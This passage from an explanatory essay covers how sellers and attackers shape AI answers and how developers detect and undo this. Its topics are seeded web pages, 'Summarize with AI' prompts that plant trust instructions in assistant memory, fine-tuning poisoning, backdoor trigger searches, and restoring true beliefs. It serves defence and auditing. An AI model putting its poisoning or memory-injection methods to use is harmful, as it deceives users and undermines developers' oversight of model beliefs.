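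Success with one assistant also doesn't predict success with another. ChatGPT and Gemini shared no source websites in 77% of comparisons on the same question. The ten most frequent websites made up only 18–24% of the sources shown, and it took 55 to 90 websites to account for half.

Some sources are easier to seed than others. Among AI Overviews that displayed sources, 35% included Reddit and 30% included YouTube, where almost anyone can post. ChatGPT relied more on publications such as TechRadar and Tom's Guide, where a seller would have to persuade a reviewer. However, a language model sorted the websites into types, and the researchers did not systematically check its classifications. Business deals can also influence the choice of sources, since OpenAI and Google both have agreements for access to Reddit's data.

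The audit also gives a rough idea of k. OpenAI's API, which software developers use to access its models, reports both the pages a search returned and those the answer cited. On average, a search returned 37 pages and the answer cited three. Two seeded pages would be about 5% of the returned pages but could be two-thirds of the citations. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the 37 pages the model used, or how much each one influenced the answer.

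The API's results also differ from what ordinary users get. When the researchers sent the same question to the consumer version and the API within a fraction of a second, the two shared only 12% of their source websites. For ChatGPT, manufacturers' sites such as Nvidia's appeared more often through the API. A test through the API could therefore overestimate how often shoppers see a seller's own pages.

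### A planted ranking and a failed imitation

Thomas Germain of the BBC was the writer who ranked himself first among hot-dog-eating tech journalists. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he published a similar page about traffic officers who excel at hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for the topic during their conversation, Google's AI Overview described two of the officers he had invented.

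Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's search data for the hot-dog topic was a flat line. A market such as headphones already has plenty of pages competing for the k places, so Germain's speed and ease don't carry over to it.

A second attempt on the same topic is more informative. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article naming herself the winner of a later contest, but the chatbot still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this happened mainly because several other pages already connected him with the title, including his own BBC article, which said the claim was false. If so, a page that debunks a claim can still help keep that claim in the chatbot's answer. This is one failed attempt with an untested explanation, but it fits the k-page account, because a newcomer with one page has to compete with all the existing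 pages.

Germain also says he found companies influencing answers about health products and personal finance. He mentions a study in which ChatGPT, when asked for the best option of some kind, cited a blog post by a company that ranked itself first in about 44% of cases. He doesn't name the study, so readers can't check its questions or methods. The figure is compatible with the audit's results because an answer can cite a seller's blog along with several review sites, and because the audit covered only physical products.

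### Instructions aimed at an assistant's memory

Some companies try to influence an AI assistant through its user. Microsoft (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt includes a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If stored, that instruction can influence conversations long after the user has forgotten the button.

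Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. These were real businesses, not criminal groups, in fields including finance, health and law. Some went beyond asking for trust and tried to store whole paragraphs of advertising copy. Free software for adding such buttons to a website probably explains why so many unrelated companies used the same method.

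These are counts of attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many people clicked the buttons, how many assistants stored the notes or whether any recommendation changed. Its story of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions on a poisoned assistant's advice is invented. The researchers say that the method's success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases Microsoft's Copilot no longer behaved as earlier reports had described. More than 31 companies have probably tried this, because a search of emails misses buttons on websites.

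Competing evidence offers little protection against a stored note, because the assistant treats the note as the user's own preference, which independent reviews don't contradict. The note can also increase the weight of pages found by search. In the drill example, one seeded page among five has 20% of the weight. If a note to trust that manufacturer tripled the page's weight, its share would rise to 43%. Microsoft adds that the trust could extend to anything on the site, including comments by strangers.

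Influence through a note in an assistant's memory is easier to detect than a preference planted in training, at least for the person affected. Most assistants let users view and delete stored notes. Users can also ask the same question with memory switched off to see whether a note changed the recommendation.

### Ten examples in a thousand

A seller might also try to get promotional examples into developers' fine-tuning data. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested how well such poisoning works by fine-tuning 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones (about 1% of the data). In the poisoned examples, the response to a creative task, such as writing a poem from a title, mentioned a chosen year, animal, place or person.

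The attack used no trigger phrase and counted as successful if the fine-tuned model mentioned the chosen item when it did the same task with new inputs. On the poem task, the average success rate was 38.8%, and 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70% with the most effective kind of poison. The item appeared in fewer than 0.5% of responses to other tasks on average, and standard benchmark scores changed by about one percentage point. Model size made no consistent difference.

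Repetition within each example mattered most in the poem task. When the poisoned examples had to include one exact word or name, the average success rate was 57.7% with five mentions per example and 26.0% with one. Success fell from 33.7% for 100-word responses to 11.4% for 1,000-word responses.

The ten poisoned examples were about 1% of the fine-tuning data but 100% of the examples for the task they targeted. The 1,000 ordinary examples came from 20 other tasks, and none was a poem. Since nothing in the fine-tuning data competed with the poison, much as in the backdoor experiments, the small number of examples doesn't clearly support the fixed-count hypothesis.

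The training method had an even larger effect. The main results come from LoRA. In a direct comparison, the average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% with full fine-tuning, which changes all the parameters. The researchers suggest that the poisoning signal is less diluted when fewer parameters change, though the two methods also used different learning rates.

None of the chosen items was a brand, and mentioning a name in a poem is very different from recommending a product. The results for people's names are probably the closest guide. After training on examples with five mentions of one particular person, models included that person in 50.4% of poems. When the poison used various names from a list and any name on it counted, the rate was only 12.7%. This suggests that promoting one brand would be easier than promoting a loose group of them. By contrast, poison containing just seven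 different years taught models to use about 39, most of them absent from the poison. Tests with product questions would be needed to see whether the pattern for names applies to brands.

### Marketing or deception

Many page edits that make assistants more likely to recommend a product also help readers. A drill maker's page is more useful if it adds battery test results, links to its sources and answers common questions. Search engines have also long encouraged sellers to describe their products in the words that customers use. Optimisation can also help small firms. In the Bing experiment, real brands beat equally plausible unknown ones by nearly two to one before any manipulation, presumably because the model recognised the names. A new company with a better camera would have to overcome that disadvantage.

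Critics can reply that a page's rank then depends on the seller's skill at optimisation, which is unrelated to the product. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that this could further favour companies with the money to influence these systems. Shoppers are also in a weaker position than with ordinary search results. Visitors to a manufacturer's website know who wrote it and can discount the praise, but a chatbot may repeat the same praise as its own recommendation, as ChatGPT's high rate of first-person recommendations suggests.

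Li, Shao and colleagues cite the view that optimisation and manipulation differ in intent, not mechanism. That standard is hard to apply because outsiders can't observe intent and every seller intends to sell. Observable features of the content are a more practical test. A true, signed description of a drill is ordinary marketing, even if the manufacturer wrote it with chatbots in mind. Content becomes deceptive when its claims are false, when its author pretends to be an independent customer, or when the page includes text for the assistant that human visitors can't see.

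Sources that falsely appear independent are especially a problem in retrieval, where an assistant that reads five pages may treat them as five separate opinions. If one company secretly wrote two of them, the assistant counts that company's opinion twice, even if every sentence on both pages is true. Fact-checking the pages would not reveal their shared source, but disclosing who wrote them would.

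Google makes a similar distinction. Its spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search. They prohibit hidden text, large numbers of pages made mainly to raise search rankings, and giving away products in exchange for reviews that link to the seller. They permit paid links with the proper label, press releases, and sponsored articles that a publisher runs for its own readers. Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results.

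According to the trade publication PPC Land (2026), Google added the explicit mention of AI responses to its policy on 15 May 2026 to clarify existing rules, not to create new ones. The policy's effect on seeded content is hard to judge without enforcement figures. It is less clear how it applies to a company that openly ranks itself first on its own blog, and the policy does not bind assistants from companies other than Google.

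At the end of August 2026, the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which brought it under the strictest duties of the EU's Digital Services Act. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, OpenAI must now address systemic risks, including risks to consumers who buy online, and accept independent audits. Sellers are subject to older laws against misleading advertising, such as the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and the US Federal Trade Commission Act. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) argues that governance should focus on disclosure and the concentration of influence. A disclosure rule would be easier to enforce against a named manufacturer's sponsored reviews than against anonymous forum posts, because an investigator would first have to find out who wrote the posts.

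## Detecting planted beliefs and restoring true ones

Platform rules and disclosure laws won't keep all deceptive text off the web, so developers have to plan for some of it reaching their models. They can filter the text before training, test the model afterwards and check its answers in use. If the model still learns a falsehood, they have to repair it.

### Filtering before training

Quality filters score whole pages, so a planted comment hardly affects the score. The average comment in Graf and colleagues' test would make up less than 4% of a 1,000-word page. Scoring each comment separately would not solve the problem, because a false claim about a drug can be as fluent as a true one.

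Stricter quality filters would also remove a lot of true text. In the same test, the quality classifier rejected 53% of the English pages that reached it. The researchers had replaced only the comments on these ordinary web pages, so nearly all the text lost was genuine.

Graf and colleagues propose three more targeted defences, none of which they tested:

- **Comment-aware extraction.** The program that extracts a page's text could drop the comments or filter them separately. Few pages have comments, and the articles above them would stay in the corpus.
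- **Provenance filtering.** The developer could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. By the researchers' counts, these are about 0.8% of all pages. The cost would be higher on forums and question-and-answer sites, where users write nearly everything.
- **Snapshot comparison.** The developer could compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat newly added comments as a higher risk. Most new comments are honest, though, and a page that is new to the crawler has no earlier copy. It may be more useful to look for the same claim appearing on many unrelated pages between two crawls.

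WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comments, so changing its default settings to require accounts or limit how often people can post could also make mass commenting much harder.

None of this stops someone who publishes on their own websites. A developer could address that by limiting how many documents from a group of linked sources may support the same claim. The limit would have to cover the whole group, because the Pravda network has about 150 websites, and allowing ten documents from each would still admit about 1,500 copies of a story.

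There appear to be no published tests of such limits. The difficulty is working out which sources are linked. Shared owners and page templates are useful clues. The five-word matching that researchers used to find Chinese state media would catch copied text, but not the same story reworded by a chatbot. It would also catch honest news-agency reports, so a limit, like deduplication, could raise the planted share of the topic.

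### Testing many facts instead of general ability

A broad benchmark contains too few questions about a planted claim to reveal it, as in the medical experiment. If an attack makes a model fail 20 more of MMLU's 14,042 questions, the model's score falls by 0.14 percentage points.

Tian and Rizoiu found a difference of about this size. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on false capitals scored 0.31 points lower on MMLU than one trained on the true capitals, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

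Scores on individual subjects didn't clearly reveal the attack either. Scores on the "global facts" questions fell 12 points below the original model's, but scores on abstract algebra, which has nothing to do with capitals, also fell by at least 10 points. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes a similar problem with a different attack. Changing 1.1% of a model's parameters inserted false biomedical facts while performance on other biomedical tasks held up.

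A more sensitive test starts from a trusted reference, such as a gazetteer or a drug formulary. The auditor turns each entry into a question with the true answer and several plausible false ones, then calculates the model's margin between the true answer and the false ones. Even a clean model gets many obscure facts wrong, so errors alone don't show that a belief was planted. The best evidence is a large change in the margin from an earlier version of the model, especially if the new version gives the same wrong answer to several wordings of the question.

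Testing a random sample of facts is unlikely to find a small attack. Suppose the reference contains a million facts and an attacker has changed ten. A sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. Testing the whole reference is feasible for a developer because scoring a few short answers takes little compute. An auditor with a smaller budget should concentrate on subjects where someone would gain from a lie and where little true text exists.

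The auditor should also read some answers that the model writes itself. In three model families, Tian and Rizoiu found answers that stated the planted claim even though the true answer had the higher probability in a direct comparison. They found no answers that stated the truth when the planted claim had the higher probability. A model that fails the comparison therefore needs attention, but one that passes may still state the planted claim in its own answers.

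### What ToxScreen can find

Most methods for detecting poisoned models look for triggers. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and tested whether an auditor could recover the triggers. The auditor had the model's parameters and knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but did not have the training data or a clean version of the model.

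In the most successful method, the researchers inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often each set off the bad behaviour. They also added the real trigger to the list. It ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. So an auditor could often recognise the trigger after trying it, but a real auditor would first have to think of trying it.

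Three methods that used the model's gradients to construct candidate triggers never found the real trigger. They produced strings that could make the model misbehave for other reasons. The researchers could filter out many of these strings by measuring how each one affected the link between the model's parameters and the behaviour, but this filtering also requires a list of candidates.

One attack in *ToxScreen* is close to belief manipulation. The researchers trained models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, with no special word in the prompt. In the strongest version at each of six model sizes, 55–100% of answers that discussed him were negative. Hughes and colleagues say this attack can't be detected by a search over tokens or by anyone who doesn't already suspect the target.

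An auditor who suspects a particular target can ask the model about that target. To find unsuspected targets, an auditor could ask the same neutral questions about thousands of companies and public figures, then compare the tone of the answers with that of an earlier version of the model. Another developer's model would be a less reliable comparison because it may have learned from different text.

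Hughes and colleagues also suggest watching scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Their poisoned models' scores differed from those of matched clean models by up to 10%, while scores on three other benchmarks changed little. But the auditor in their scenario has no matched clean model for comparison. Steering a model's opinion of a person tended to raise its TruthfulQA score, which most people would take as an improvement.

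### Checking medical answers against known relationships

A developer can also check each answer for falsehoods without knowing whether anyone poisoned the model. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes a way to do this for medicine using a knowledge graph, a database of concepts and the relationships between them, such as "aspirin / may treat / headache". The graph, BIOS, comes from PubMed articles and abstracts. After the researchers removed synonyms, it had 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relationships.

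The screen works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 extracts the medical claims from an answer and writes each as a concept, a relationship and another concept.
2. A smaller language model, MedCPT, finds the closest terms in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". If the graph contains an exact match, the screen ignores the approximate ones.
3. The screen looks up the resulting relationship. If the graph contains it, the claim passes, and if not, the screen flags the claim as possible misinformation.
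4. For negative claims, it reverses the result. The claim "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" passes because the graph contains no entry saying that aspirin may treat it.

For whole passages, the screen had a sensitivity of 91.9%, meaning that it flagged 91.9% of the harmful ones. Its precision was 80.3%, so about one in five flagged passages was harmless. The F1 score, which combines the two, was

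F1 = 2 × (0.803 × 0.919) / (0.803 + 0.919) = 0.857

The screen would probably perform worse in use than these figures suggest. The researchers also report that it classified 78.1% of passages correctly. Together, the three percentages imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the screen flagged about 56% of the harmless ones.

Suppose instead that 70 of 1,000 answers are harmful, close to the rate in the model with 0.001% poison. At the same error rates, the screen would flag 64 of those 70 and about 525 of the 930 harmless answers, so only 11% of its flags would be correct. Harmless answers in ordinary use may be easier to match than those in the test, but the developer would need to measure this before relying on the screen.

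Extraction seems to cause many of the false alarms. With manually extracted claims, the F1 score rose only slightly, to 0.865, but the published figures imply that about 22% of harmless passages were flagged. That test evidently used a different mix of passages, so the comparison is rough. When the researchers skipped extraction and tested claims taken directly from the graph and scrambled versions of them, F1 was 0.993.

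A relationship may also be missing from the graph because it is new, not false. The screen would flag a correct statement about a drug approved after the graph was built, and a developer who blocked flagged answers would block correct information about the latest treatments. If medical opinion changed, the screen would keep passing the old advice until someone updated the graph. The graph also can't record that trials disagree, because a relationship is either present or absent. Doses and patient groups don't fit easily into three-part claims either.

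The graph also depends on its sources. Researchers cited the invented disease bixonimania in peer-reviewed papers, so a graph built automatically from the medical literature could include planted claims.

NYU Langone describes the screen as near real-time and easy to run on consumer hardware. The hardware claim can only apply to the matching, because the tested version sends each answer to GPT-4. The screen would also be hard to extend to brand preferences, because no reference work records which brand is better, for example Citroën or Renault.

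Another option is to put correct evidence in the prompt. This did not significantly reduce harm in the medical experiment, but the search found only nine different PubMed abstracts for all the test prompts, and nothing ensured that they contradicted the false claims. More specific evidence worked better in Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment. When the prompt included an explanation of how arson charges differ from other legal action, none of 12 answers from the poisoned models claimed arson arrests, although three still gave a wrong number of charges.

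### How much true text would outweigh the false

Once an audit has found a planted belief, the obvious remedy is to add true documents on the same subject. The competition formula gives the required counter-dose. Rearranged for a target probability p of the planted answer, it becomes

n_t / n_f = (w_f / w_t) × (1 − p) / p

If true and false documents have equal weight, a planted answer has a probability of 50% when there is one true document for each false one. Cutting that probability to 5% takes 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 true documents for each false one.

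| Target probability of the planted answer | True documents per planted one | With 250 planted documents | With 2,000 planted documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 250 | 2,000 |
| 20% | 4 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 10% | 9 | 2,250 | 18,000 |
| 5% | 19 | 4,750 | 38,000 |
| 1% | 99 | 24,750 | 198,000 |

If each planted document had twice the weight of a true one, reaching the 5% target would take 38 true documents per planted one. That is still 19 times the amount of true text that gave 50%.

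Removing 18 of every 19 planted documents would have the same effect as multiplying the true text by 19. A filter that also removed half the true text would have to remove 37 of every 38 planted documents. Adding true text may be impractical for a famous subject because so much would be needed. For a small company with 20 true pages and 250 planted ones, someone would have to either find or write 4,730 more true pages or find and remove all but one of the planted pages.

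The formula describes training on true and false text together. No experiment has tested it at 19 to 1, but some have come fairly close. False statements made up 18% of the statements in the capitals experiment and 10% in the one on 52 facts, and in both, the planted answers got roughly the share that the formula predicts. Both experiments used far heavier exposure than a web attacker could expect, so it is uncertain whether the formula would hold at lower exposure.

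### Correcting a model that has already learned the falsehood

Restoring a true belief should take much less true text if that text is added after the poisoning. In the simplified model of further training, with a step size r of 0.1, about 210 true statements would reduce the probability of the planted answer from 50% to 5%, and about 265 would reduce it from 99% to 5%. These numbers depend on the language model's current belief, not on how many planted documents produced it. They assume that the new training text contains no planted documents.

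In experiments, training on true statements quickly restored correct answers to direct questions about capitals, but Tian and Rizoiu found that it did not always restore decisions that depended on those facts. An auditor should therefore test a repaired model on tasks that use the fact as well as on direct questions.

The wording of a correction matters. *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* describes an experiment with documents that stated a false claim and warned that it was false. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres. Models tended to believe such claims even when the documents repeated the warning many times or presented the story as fiction. Adding specific corrections, such as the name of the real winner, lowered the average belief rate across six claims, but only to 39.9%.

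A page that debunks a claim may therefore count partly as planted text in the competition formula. Corrective text would be safer if it stated the truth without repeating the falsehood. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) instead proposes making 5–10% of the fine-tuning data false claims, each labelled as false and paired with the correct information. This could work better than debunking in ordinary documents if the examples train the model to reject the claim when asked about it. A developer should test that before deliberately adding falsehoods.

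Variety among the documents also matters. *Believe It or Not* reports that the belief score for one implanted claim fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000, repeating them to keep the amount of training the same. If restoring a true fact works the same way, a thousand differently written pages would do more than a thousand copies of one page. A language model can easily write such pages, but someone has to check that they are correct.

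### Unrelated text, editing and pruning

Further training on unrelated clean text is easier because the developer doesn't need to know which belief is wrong, but it is unreliable. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, models from four families kept the planted false capitals after training on text that left out the affected countries, while the same amount of training on the true capitals suppressed the false ones. Ordinary chat fine-tuning removed most of the planted brand preference in Graf and colleagues' larger models, perhaps because that preference was tied to the format of the planted text.

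Editing changes selected parameters so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question. The attack that changed 1.1% of a medical model's parameters was an edit of this kind, and a developer could use the same technique to replace a planted fact with the true one. Editing doesn't need much text, but it may change little more than the direct answer. In the experiments reported in *Believe It or Not*, editing did not produce deeply held beliefs, but training on many synthetic documents often did.

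Unlearning usually trains a model to make an unwanted answer less probable. It doesn't by itself teach the correct answer, so a model that unlearns "Berlin" as the capital of France may answer "Madrid". Also training the model on true statements would avoid this.

Pruning, which deletes parameters, is cruder still. Hughes and colleagues pruned half the attention heads, which pass information between tokens. Backdoors that made models answer harmful requests then worked about half as often, and the models kept about three-quarters of their MMLU score. Pruning was less useful against backdoors that made a model's tone negative. At the heaviest level of pruning, the negative tone became more common as general ability collapsed. Opinions may be spread too widely through a network for pruning to remove them.

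Repairing the parameters also leaves the planted pages on the web, where a chatbot with search can still find them. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) studied AI agents that shared a searchable web. False beliefs could persist after the agent that invented them stopped posting, presumably because its earlier posts were still available. Interventions cut the rate of false belief from 84.4% to as low as 27.8%, and refuting the specific claim worked better than general warnings.

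Refutations may thus help a model that reads them in its prompt, even though they work poorly as training text. A developer could let the search tool find fact-checks but, in the training corpus, remove them or rewrite them as plain true statements. The developer should also keep a list of the planted documents and exclude them from later training runs, since the next crawl will probably collect them again.
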